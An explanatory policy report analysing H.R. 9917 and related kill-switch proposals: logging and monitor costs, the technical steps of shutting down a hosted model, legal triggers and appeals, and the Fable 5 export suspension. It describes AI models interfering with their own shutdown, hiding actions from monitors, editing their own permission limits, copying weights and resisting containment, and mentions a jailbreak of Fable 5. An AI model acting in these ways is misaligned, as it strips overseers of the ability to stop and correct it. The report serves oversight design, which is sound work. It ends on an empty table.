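The Stop Rogue AI Act addresses logging through the organisations on whose networks agents operate. According to Josh Gottheimer's office, the proposed federal standards aim for a continuous inventory of every agent on an organisation's systems, proof of who built and operates each one, real-time monitoring, and the means to revoke an agent's access at any moment. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) also mentions tamper-proof logs. Logs need this protection because an agent with administrator rights could erase its own traces. The usual solution is to send the log to a separate machine where the agent can add entries but cannot change old ones.

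The standards would be guidance for most businesses, but federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. A voluntary standard would therefore become a condition of selling to the government. This approach has a clear advantage over logging by developers because a hospital, for example, can record what an agent does on its network regardless of where the agent's model runs or who made it. However, the hospital cannot record what the agent does elsewhere, and it usually cannot record why the agent took an action.

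### A trillion tokens a day

Keeping logs sounds expensive, and for text it is surprisingly cheap. Suppose a large developer's models process a trillion tokens a day, a round number chosen for illustration. A token of English text averages about four characters, and each character takes one byte to store:

- 10¹² tokens × 4 bytes = 4 × 10¹² bytes, or 4 terabytes a day
- 4 terabytes × 183 days ≈ 730 terabytes, or about 0.7 petabytes in six months

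Holding six months of text would cost about $15,000 a month, or $176,000 a year, at an assumed cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month. The yearly cost is less than 0.04 percent of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a company to be covered by H.R. 9917.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Agents make it too high because software typically sends the whole history of a task back to the model at every step. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes about 5 million tokens, but the finished transcript has only 100,000. In that case, a log that stores each new piece once is about 50 times smaller than one that stores every request in full. Images, sound and video have the opposite effect on the estimate.

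The definition of telemetry could change the figure far more than either. An investigator who wanted to know why a model acted as it did might ask for its internal calculations as well as its words. If a model has 100 layers of calculation and each layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, recording them all would take 2 megabytes per token and 2 exabytes a day, 500,000 times the size of the text. H.R. 9917 probably does not require a company to record any of this, but a rule that defined telemetry carelessly could.

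Reading the logs is a much bigger job than storing them. A trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so it would take more than six million people to read a single day's log. Companies therefore have to rely on automatic monitors, and even a very accurate one creates a lot of work. If the average exchange is 2,000 tokens long, the log contains 500 million exchanges a day. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 10,000 would produce about 50,000 false alerts a day. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 520 full-time reviewers. At $100,000 a year per reviewer, that would cost $52 million a year, roughly 300 times the storage bill.

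These inputs are invented, and a company could cut the number by having a second model check the first one's alerts. The gap is still so wide that the main burden almost certainly lies in review. H.R. 9917, however, contains no express duty to review, so a company could store everything, read nothing and rarely become "aware" of an incident. To get prompt reports, a law would have to set some standard for reviewing logs, and meeting that standard would probably cost more than anything else in the logging rules.

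Security is the other serious burden. Six months of stored prompts and tool calls would be very valuable to a thief, because they would include medical questions, legal drafts and working passwords. The log of an agent that broke into a company would also contain tested instructions for doing it again. Sending a copy to a government would create a second target, and the exemption from freedom-of-information requests in H.R. 9917 would not prevent theft.

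### Customers who were promised no records

Some business customers, including hospitals and law firms, use hosted models only if the host does not keep prompts or outputs after returning the reply. The industry calls this zero data retention. The promise normally covers only content, so the host still has the account records it needs for billing.

A duty to keep all prompts for six months would force hosts to break these contracts. The EU's logging rules would not necessarily do so, because in most cases a company can record events without recording what people typed. The effect of H.R. 9917 depends on what it means to "preserve" telemetry. The most natural reading is that the host must keep what already exists, which for these customers is very little. But an official could read it as an instruction to stop deleting data from then on, which would make the host store text it had promised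 not to store.

A legal duty to preserve logs can override a company's ordinary deletion policy within days. In May 2025, in the copyright suit brought by The New York Times, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those of chats that users had erased. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments. It told business customers with zero-retention agreements that the order did not affect them, and the general duty to preserve new logs ended that September. Constitutional and data-protection law may limit how far a statute could go in requiring similar preservation.

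Several techniques would reduce the conflict, but each loses some evidence. Aggregation replaces individual records with totals, such as the number of alerts per week. California's recommendations would have developers disclose a total of this kind, the amount of computing they use to automate AI development. Totals help a regulator follow a trend, but they are nearly useless for reconstructing a single attack, and a total that covers only two or three customers may still identify them.

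Redaction removes names, account numbers and similar details before the host stores the text. Automatic redaction misses some identifying information, particularly when it comes from context. For example, a description of a rare illness in a small town can identify the patient without a name. Redaction can also remove the evidence an investigator needs most, such as the stolen password and the address of the victim's server in the log of a break-in.

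A host could also keep the full text only of exchanges that its monitor has flagged. With the assumptions above, the 50,000 false alerts would add only 400 megabytes a day, and the host would delete the other 99.99 percent of harmless exchanges. A zero-retention customer might accept that. But the host would also permanently delete anything the monitor missed, including the early steps of an attack if they had looked innocent.

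The remaining option is for the company to keep the logs and hand over only what an order specifies. This avoids a permanent government store of private conversations, and it is close to what H.R. 9917 would do. But it leaves the evidence in the custody of the company under investigation. Cryptographic hashes can help with this problem. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint. If the company deposits each day's fingerprint with a regulator, an inspector can later recalculate it from the log and detect any edit, while the regulator learns practically nothing about the log's contents from the fingerprint. However, a matching fingerprint cannot prove that the company recorded everything.

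## How a hosted model is slowed, suspended or shut down

A company that learns of an incident from its logs has to act on the machines that run the model. H.R. 9917 would require it to have four ways to do so, which take effect at different points on a request's path through a hosted service.

### The path of a request

The developer of a hosted model runs many copies of it at once, loading the weights onto groups of chips in several data centres. Each group handles dozens of requests at a time. A customer's request first reaches a gateway, a program that checks the access key (a secret code identifying the account) and turns away anyone the company has blocked. A router then passes the request to a copy with spare capacity, usually in the nearest region. That copy produces its answer one token at a time.

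Another program, the orchestrator, controls how many copies are running. If a copy crashes, the orchestrator automatically starts a replacement. This makes the service reliable, but an engineer who kills a copy will probably see it replaced within a few minutes.

### The four required actions

The first action in the July 13 text from the U.S. Congress is to "stop inference". An engineer does this by setting the orchestrator's target to zero copies of the model. The engineer can let each copy finish the answers it has started, called draining, or cut them off mid-sentence. Either way, the model stops for everyone, including the company's own staff and any agents they are running.

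To terminate user access, the operator sets the gateway to reject every request for the model. The copies stay loaded, so staff can keep studying the model and can restore service in seconds. But an internal program that bypasses the gateway will keep working.

Suspending a single account is routine, since companies already do it to customers who don't pay. Suspending a "use pattern", such as any agent scanning thousands of network addresses for weaknesses, is harder because the company must recognise the pattern in its traffic. That takes an automatic monitor, and each of its false alarms could cut off an innocent customer. The bill would require companies to be able to suspend patterns that risk a covered incident, break the law or violate the company's terms of service.

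The fourth action is to "shut down such technology". The bill does not explain how this differs from stopping inference. If the phrase adds anything, it presumably covers anything else that could bring the model back, such as queued jobs, standby copies and versions that customers have trained from the same weights. The Secretary of Homeland Security would need to settle this by rule, because a customer's version often has its own name and an engineer could easily overlook it.

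The text also sets no time limit for any of these actions. A company whose procedure took three days could claim to have the required capability, although an agent can do a great deal in that time. The Secretary could add a time limit by rule.

### Slowing a model without stopping it

TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* quotes Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, who reads the bill as seeking a graduated response, with a full stop reserved for catastrophic risk. But the July 13 text requires only the four actions above and directs the Secretary to "consider" requiring milder measures matched to the severity and immediacy of the risk. An emergency order could still require a milder measure, and a company that had never built one might be able to offer only normal service or a full stop.

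Throttling is the mildest measure on the bill's list. The company limits how many requests an account may send or how fast the model answers them. If an agent needs 500 steps to break into a network and each step takes ten seconds of inference, the attack takes about 83 minutes. If the company makes inference ten times slower, the attack takes nearly 14 hours, which gives people time to notice and respond. But a thousand slowed agents still do as much work as a hundred at full speed, so the company also has to limit their combined use.

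The company can also take chips away from the model, which the bill calls altering "compute allocation". If 100 copies can each answer ten requests a second and customers send 900 a second, halving the number of copies leaves 400 requests a second unanswered. This is a crude measure because a hospital's requests are as likely to fail as an attacker's, unless the router gives some users priority.

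A developer can disable a capability more precisely when the capability is a tool. If the developer runs the web browser or the machine on which the model's code executes, it can switch off that tool and leave ordinary conversation working. If a customer's own software supplies the tools, the developer can only refuse the requests. The developer cannot switch off knowledge in the weights, such as how to write code that exploits a security flaw. It can block such answers with a monitor or retrain the model, but retraining takes far too long for an emergency.

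The last measure is to move an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The router can do this by sending requests for the new model to the old one. If the company has no spare chips to run the old model, it must first clear the new model off some of its chips. Loading each copy of a 2-terabyte file takes a little over three minutes at 10 gigabytes per second. Prompts that customers wrote for the new model may work badly on the old one. The company must also keep suspended accounts off the backup, or a dangerous agent will continue operating with a slightly weaker model.

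The Secretary would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. California's recommendations similarly call for the least restrictive measures that would remove the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

Under the proposed federal timetable, the binding rules on shutdown capability are due 90 days after enactment, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model. Companies might therefore have to build their controls before those standards are published.

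### One shutdown, from decision to confirmation

Suppose a developer serves a model from its own data centres in three regions, and two cloud companies also sell access to it from their own servers. At 14:00 the developer decides, or is ordered, to shut it down completely. The times below are invented, and a well-prepared company could be much faster.

Staff first save evidence, because shutting down a copy of the model erases its working memory. They suspend the automatic deletion of logs and back up any files stored only on the servers' local discs. They can easily miss these files, which the orchestrator usually deletes along with the copy. If the model is doing serious damage, the company may reasonably stop it sooner and lose some evidence.

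At 14:05 staff set the gateways to refuse the model to every account, which is quicker than cancelling keys one by one. Gateways often cache recent approvals to save time, so some keys keep working for a few minutes. Staff may also forget that the model has several names. Requests for "latest" and for a dated version may use the same weights, so blocking only one name leaves the model available under the other.

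The routers come next, at 14:10. Removing the copies from a router's list stops new requests from reaching them, but answers already in progress continue. At 50 tokens a second, a 30,000-token answer takes ten minutes. That delay is harmless for an ordinary user, but an agent could use it to issue more commands, so in an emergency the company should cut the connections.

At 14:15 staff set the number of copies to zero in all three regions. A region with a network fault may not receive the instruction and would then keep following the previous one. Disaster-recovery software may also treat the sudden loss of every copy as an outage and start standby copies elsewhere. Even if the command works on 99.9 percent of 2,000 copies, two are still running, and at 50 requests each they could serve 100 users or agents.

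Shutdown takes longer on partner clouds. If the developer has no direct control over their servers, it has to call each partner and ask. The partner's staff should check that the call is genuine, because an impostor could otherwise take down a service used by millions. They then work through their own version of the same steps. If the two companies haven't agreed whom to call at night or what proof to ask for, this could easily become the slowest part of the shutdown.

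By 15:00 the developer has turned to running agents and queued jobs. It can stop agents that run on its own machines, along with any programs they have started there, and cancel the passwords it has given them. An agent on a customer's machine loses access to the model, but many customers write software that switches to another company's model when the first one fails, so the agent may continue with its goal and notes intact. Queued jobs are easier to stop, but staff can more easily forget them. Customers submit batches of thousands of requests to run overnight, and unless staff empty the queue, the work will resume as soon as any copy of the model is back online.

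None of these steps reverses what an agent has already done in other people's systems. It may have created an account there, copied a database or scheduled a program to run the next morning. The developer has to go through the agent's tool calls, work out which systems it reached and warn their owners. H.R. 9917 would not require that warning, because its duty to notify covers each "operator or user" of the model, and a company the agent has broken into may be neither.

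At 16:30 the company tries to confirm that no copy of the model is still serving. Staff send test requests to every region and partner under every name the model has had, and all of them should fail. Those failures show only that the normal routes are closed, so staff also compare their chip readings with the list of jobs that should be running, to find any copy that bypasses the gateway. They can still miss a machine that is not on the company's inventory, such as one that a research team borrowed months ago. The confirmation that the bill would require therefore depends on how well the company knows where it has put the weights.

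A shutdown may also disable a model that investigators need. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, the research organisation METR examined the agents' records with a model from the same family as the models involved. The work used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI supplied free. In a full shutdown, investigators would have to use another company's model or run the stopped one in isolation.

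### Stopping, halting training and deleting

The timeline covers only a finished model that customers use. A training run is a separate job on separate chips, and closing the public service does not affect it. Halting a training run is technically simple. The software saves the weights at intervals, so engineers can later resume from the last saved version. If a run on 50,000 chips saves its weights once an hour, an abrupt halt wastes half an hour of work on average, which costs about $50,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

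A model can act in the world while it is still in training, because developers now let models practise with tools and learn from the results. Each attempt involves inference, so a duty to "stop inference" might cover this kind of training, but the July 13 text does not include training among its four actions, which leaves the point open to interpretation. SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, explicitly covered training. It would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a model, and it defined a full shutdown to include the training itself. California's new recommendations also include halting training, according to Al Bayan.

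Deleting a model's weights goes beyond stopping the model and is very hard to verify. An inspector can see that a chip is idle but cannot prove that nobody kept another copy of the weights.

The bill instead requires the company to preserve the weights. Investigators need them to run the model again in isolation and see whether it repeats the behaviour recorded in its logs. Preserving the weights also lets the company restart the model if the Secretary withdraws the order or a court overturns it.

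The drawback is that a dangerous model still exists, so somebody could steal or restart it. A company can reduce this risk by encrypting the weights and dividing the key between two people, so that neither can open them alone. The July 13 text does not require such protection or specify how long the company must keep the weights.

### Controls outside the model

In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Those tests do not show how often a model would do so in ordinary use, but they are a good reason not to rely on the model's cooperation. The orchestrator can kill a copy whether or not the model cooperates, whereas an instruction to stop typed into an agent's conversation works only if the agent follows it.

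Bhargava told TechTarget that the models themselves need the shutdown functionality and that other companies' products can then build on it. Bhargava is right that the model's provider has to do most of the work, but the controls belong in the software and machines around the model, where its outputs cannot change them.

Shutdown controls are harder to secure when a company also uses agents to manage its own servers. An agent with permission to start copies of a model may also be able to restart one that an engineer has stopped, or to change the list of machines that staff use to confirm a shutdown. The controls therefore need accounts and passwords that no agent can use, and a way to cut the power if the software fails. They also need protection from people, since a criminal who gained access could switch off the service and demand a ransom. Requiring two employees to approve a shutdown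 makes such an attack harder, but it can delay a legitimate shutdown when one of them is unavailable.

### California's containment plans and drills

California's November 2026 recommendations address much of this more directly than H.R. 9917. They would require companies to develop what the Governor calls "verified risk-containment protocols". According to Al Bayan, a company would prepare its protocol with its cloud providers, and the protocol would cover disabling agents, restricting access and halting training. Independent technical bodies would test it periodically. Involving cloud providers should shorten the slowest part of the timeline above, because they and the company would have to agree in advance on who does what.

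The tests would look for ways a shutdown might fail. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the company would have to test whether the model could resist, whether it could copy its weights elsewhere and whether outsiders could get at the controls. Wiblin strongly supports the plan, but Al Bayan's news report also mentions resistance and copying. A bill would still have to specify how often the tests take place and what counts as passing.

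The cheapest drill is a meeting in which staff talk through the procedure. This can reveal that nobody has the partner's telephone number, but not that a command fails. A company can also shut down one region at a quiet hour, or set up a separate service with artificial traffic and shut all of it down. The evaluator could hide an extra copy of the model beforehand and see whether staff find it before they confirm that the model is off. Stopping the whole live service would be the most realistic test, but it would disrupt customers, so companies will probably do it rarely, if at all.

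H.R. 9917 does not expressly require drills. Its verification step comes only after the company has carried out an order, so the company might not discover that a procedure doesn't work until it has to use it. The bill's definition of a covered incident also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so a company whose model sabotaged a shutdown in a drill would have no duty under the bill to report it. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since companies would test less if every bad result counted as an incident. But a separate, confidential report of failed drills would give the regulator information it badly needs.

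California may not have enough qualified evaluators at first. According to The Next Web, SB 813, which the state enacted in 2026, requires it to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. The governor has told agencies to move faster. Wiblin warns that there are too few qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028 in any case, though lawmakers could bring that forward with a two-thirds majority or a special session.

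### The "stop" requirement in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a more limited switch. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. These people normally work for the organisation that uses the system, and Article 26 requires that organisation to choose staff with the necessary training and authority. Article 14, like the other high-risk rules, does not yet apply.

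The button stops one organisation's use of one system. If an employer buys software that ranks job applicants with a hosted model, a manager must be able to halt the ranking, but the model can keep serving every other customer. Article 14 also gives the manager no control over the model's developer. According to TechTarget, some American companies are seeking a similar power by contract, asking suppliers for kill-switch clauses because they cannot control a hosted system that misbehaves inside their network.

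The concept of a safe state would be a useful addition to the American bill. Hiring software can reach one easily because people can read the applications themselves. A machine holding a heavy load may have to lower it before stopping. An agent that moves money between accounts could leave a payment half finished if its inference ends at the wrong moment, so the safest routine stop lets it complete or reverse the current step. But if the agent is the source of the danger, the company may want to prevent even that step. A shutdown plan therefore needs both a routine stop and an immediate one, and it should specify in advance who chooses between them.

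## Who could order a shutdown, on what grounds, and with what appeal

Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Believing that a model was dangerous would not be enough, so the Secretary's power depends on how "covered incident" is defined. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described the power as reaching any model "that the government deems too dangerous", which is broader than the bill's July 13 text.

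### The four covered incidents

The bill lists four kinds of incident. None of them counts if it happens during red-teaming or other structured testing.

- Interference: someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the technology down.
- Serious harm: the technology does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage.
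- Concealment: the technology hides one of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control: the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill gives four examples of loss of control. The technology may disobey instructions in critical infrastructure or another "high-stakes context", change its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorised access to its own weights.

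Only the serious-harm trigger requires harm, so an order can come before anyone is hurt if a warning sign has appeared in real use. For example, if a coding agent edited the file limiting its own permissions because the limit was slowing down a routine task, it would have changed a safety restriction without permission. The Secretary could presumably act even if nobody lost any money.

Under the exclusion for testing, however, the Secretary cannot issue an order if a model sabotages its own shutdown in a drill, and has to wait until it does so with a real customer. This is a serious gap, because a test is the safest place to discover such behaviour. Another provision might partly fill it by requiring a company to be able to suspend any account or pattern of use that the Secretary identifies as "posing a risk" of a covered incident, so it could apply before an incident happens. But the text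 requires only the ability to suspend, and it is unclear whether the company would have to use it whenever the Secretary named an account.

### Facts and judgements about a model's goals

Officials can count deaths, but attributing them to a model is harder when, for example, a doctor approved the wrong dose that the model suggested. Ordinary failures can cause $100 million in economic damage, as when a coding model writes a faulty update that costs 10,000 businesses $10,000 each. California's existing definition of catastrophic risk refers to a single event, according to Jefferson Public Radio. H.R. 9917 has no such limit, so a Secretary might add up small losses over many months.

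Interference also leaves physical evidence, since logs can show that a command was sent and that copies of the model kept running. A network fault would leave similar evidence, so somebody still has to establish the cause. The text does not specify whose interference counts, so an employee who ignored the instruction or an intruder who restarted the model would apparently qualify, as would the model itself. That seems sensible, because the model is still running in each case.

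Concealment and loss of control are much harder to establish, and the bill does not define a model's "intention". If an agent deletes a file and leaves this out of its report, it may be hiding the deletion or just summarising badly. Investigators could learn more by running the same task many times. If the agent omitted the deletion in 90 of 100 runs when told that a monitor would read its report, but in only 5 of 100 when told that nobody would, they could reasonably infer concealment. These tests take time, so an official in an emergency would probably have to decide without them.

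The definition of loss of control also requires judging what people intended. Suppose a criminal rents access to an agent and tells it to break into a bank, and it obeys. The criminal intended this goal and the developer did not. If it is enough that the developer didn't intend it, almost any misuse counts as a loss of control, including petty misuse. If the criminal counts as an "operator" whose intention decides the question, the break-in doesn't count until the losses reach $100 million.

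Ordinary mistakes raise a similar problem. An agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong database at a power company has behaved contrary to instructions in critical infrastructure, but it was pursuing the goal it had been given. A court would have to decide whether the bill's examples are enough by themselves or whether the agent must also have pursued an unintended goal. The text would be easier to apply if it relied on acts that can be seen in a log, such as copying the weights or disabling a monitor. Two of the four examples already come close to this. The Secretary could not make this change by rule, because the yearly power to update definitions covers only the terms "covered entity" and "covered technology".

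### From the determination to the court

The Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto an order. The text sets no standard of proof for the determination and gives the company no right to a hearing beforehand.

The order must require action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". It may include any of the four actions that a company must be able to take, or a milder one. Proportionality is the only express limit on what the Secretary can demand. The Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules. The text does not expressly require this for individual orders, though an order that closed a hospital's systems over a minor incident would surely be disproportionate. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the determination,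 the actions ordered and the company involved, but the text sets no deadline.

If the Secretary issued an order at 9:00 on Monday, March 1, 2027, the company would have 48 hours, until 9:00 on Wednesday, to petition for reconsideration. The order would stay in effect in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to reply, so a company that used its full 48 hours would have an answer by Monday, March 8. If the Secretary didn't reply, the petition would count as refused, which would give the company a definite date but leave a court with no new reasons to examine.

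The company would have until April 30 to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. That deadline is 60 days from the order, not from the refusal. The bill does not require a company to petition the Secretary first. Going straight to court might be quicker, because courts often treat an order as not yet final while the agency is reconsidering it at the same party's request. An appeals court can usually suspend an agency's order during its review, and the bill's bar on automatic suspension applies only to petitions to the Secretary. Whether this procedure satisfies due process is a separate constitutional question.

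Only the company has an express right to appeal. A hospital that depended on the model would get notice of the order "to the extent practicable", but the bill gives it no way to challenge the decision.

The order also has no expiry date, and the text does not require the Secretary to lift it once the danger has passed. After 60 days, a company that had repaired the fault would have missed both deadlines and would depend on the Secretary's goodwill. This is probably an oversight, and Congress could correct it by letting the company apply again when circumstances change.

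### Penalties

A company that violates the bill faces a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violates the provisions on emergency orders. Defying an emergency order could therefore cost up to $140 million over seven days and $1.2 billion over 60 days. How much this would deter a company depends on its revenue.

The higher maximum penalty, $20 million a day, also applies to the duties that accompany an order, so a company could shut its model down promptly and still face that penalty for failing to preserve telemetry or notify users. The Secretary must weigh the company's culpability, its record, its good-faith efforts and whether it disclosed the violation voluntarily, which makes the maximum unlikely for a minor lapse such as a forgotten email. Minor violations and technical defects don't count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery.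 The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue over a violation that has happened or appears imminent.

The company is entitled to notice and a hearing before the Secretary fines it. A shutdown could easily cost it more than a fine, but any hearing on a shutdown would come afterwards. Emergency powers often work this way because the government cannot wait, but the lack of a prior hearing is a reason to make the later review quick and thorough.

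### Other answers to who decides

The other designs put the decision with different people and use different grounds.

| Design | Who decides | Grounds | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917, July 13 text | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | A covered company's technology |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's own judgement | Its own model |
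| FRONTIER Act, July version | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, deployment or internal use |
| California's recommendations | State officials | A system is dangerous and the company refuses to contain it | The AI system |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk | The model's availability on the EU market |

Kennedy's Emergency Button Act would not give the government power to order a shutdown, so there would be no order to appeal. An administration could not use the switch against a company it disliked, but a company that had misjudged its own model could leave it running without violating any order.

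The FRONTIER Act's standard concerns future harm, so the commerce secretary could presumably act on the test results that H.R. 9917 excludes. But officials would have to predict a catastrophe and show that it was near. An agent that hid a harmless file from its monitor could trigger H.R. 9917 but not the FRONTIER Act, while an unreleased model that tests showed could soon cause mass deaths could trigger only the FRONTIER Act.

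California's panel would let officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The company would have the first chance to act, which should keep the number of orders low, since most companies will stop an obviously dangerous model themselves. A statute would have to specify how long a company can delay before the delay counts as refusal. A day would be too long when an agent is breaking into networks. An order meant to take effect immediately would presumably stay in force during any appeal, as orders under H.R. 9917 would during reconsideration.

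Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, but under Article 101 a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any resulting promises binding. It has had these enforcement powers since August 2026. They are better suited to a deliberate withdrawal from the market than to an emergency that requires action within hours, and they would not stop the model outside the EU.

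### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government has already caused the shutdown of a commercial AI model by using an export law. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. Three days later, the government directed the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive also covered its own foreign employees.

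The directive came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* explains that the bureau used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a particular company that it needs a licence, and relied on the deemed-export rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Both belong to the Export Administration Regulations, which the department issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

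Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, even though the order's terms would have let American citizens keep their access. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites reports that the company had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Users lost the models on Anthropic's services and on partner platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models kept running. British customers had no warning, and Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* treats their experience as a reason to worry about dependence on foreign technology.

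The grounds for the order are still disputed. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, known flaws. The government's letter did not detail its concern. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That account came from a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter. In a remark quoted by the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

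The government relaxed the order in two stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, 19 days after the order.

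In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, and Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. The company also trained a new classifier, an automatic filter, to block the behaviour described in the report. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, call the episode the most significant American intervention in an AI company's operations up to that time.

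Export law fits a hosted model badly because it usually covers files or machines that pass from one party to another, and Fable's weights never left their servers. Hoefer asks whether the export is the weights, the act of inference or the capability itself. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, describes the controls as "unprecedented". According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it.

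The procedure was also weaker than the one in H.R. 9917. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules on public rulemaking and judicial review. Anthropic got its models back through negotiation, and the government never published criteria that other companies could study. Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation* connects this with an argument by Alondra Nelson, who later served on California's panel. Nelson holds that the Trump administration regulates AI through executive discretion, with little public process, rather than deregulating it.

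The government did not always need a letter to apply pressure, and there is no formal appeal against a request. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

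H.R. 9917 probably would not have permitted the June order. As far as the public record shows, nobody had died, losses were far below $100 million, and the model had not hidden anything or resisted a shutdown. Researchers had got round its safeguards, perhaps in the kind of structured testing that the bill excludes. Officials could still argue that Fable had pursued a goal its developer did not intend, so the outcome could depend on how that phrase is interpreted. But the bill would not repeal the export power. An administration that could not find a covered incident might use that power to send another private letter, and the bill's safeguards would not apply.

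### Klaassen and Frazier's objection and the sponsors' answer

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published on the legal site Lawfare on October 20, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who triggers a kill switch, what it shuts off and when using it is justified. They connect the kill-switch proposals with public alarm after the summer's incidents, citing a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity and half wanted development paused.

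The July 13 text is fairly clear about who would issue the order. But if several of the proposals become law, Homeland Security, Commerce and California could give different instructions about the same model, and H.R. 9917 has no rule on whose order prevails. The objection is stronger on what the order shuts off, because the reach of "such technology" is unsettled. It is strongest on when a shutdown is justified, because an official could describe many software faults as an unintended goal, and the text does not specify how strong the evidence must be.

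Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, as saying that the measure is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. He also expects a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop competing to exceed it. This second concern is more about the rules on shutdown capability than about shutdown orders, and the Secretary could reduce it by raising the standard each year.

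The sponsors argue that both the ability and the authority to stop a model should exist before an emergency. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process", according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A supporter argues in his office's announcement of the bill that no law now guarantees that a company can shut down its own system. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on Lieu's website, stresses that OpenAI's agents roamed the internet for four days in July without anyone stopping them.

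This answers the claim that no such power is needed, but not the complaint that the grounds are vague. The June suspension supports both sides. It happened without a kill-switch law, so rejecting H.R. 9917 would not keep the government from stopping models. It also shows that an administration will act on disputed evidence when nobody can make it publish its reasons. Anthropic, the company subject to the suspension, accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts. H.R. 9917 names a trigger, requires a report to Congress and provides access to a court, but it does not require a public statement of reasons.

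### Stopping a safe system or acting too late

An official can stop a harmless model or leave a dangerous one running. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm that an order would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of a needless shutdown. Leaving aside everything else, an order does more good than harm on average when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

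The table assumes that a shutdown lasts seven days, which is how long reconsideration can take, and costs the company and its customers $20 million a day, a figure invented for illustration. *C* is then $140 million.

| Harm the order would prevent | Probability needed to justify the order |
|---|---|
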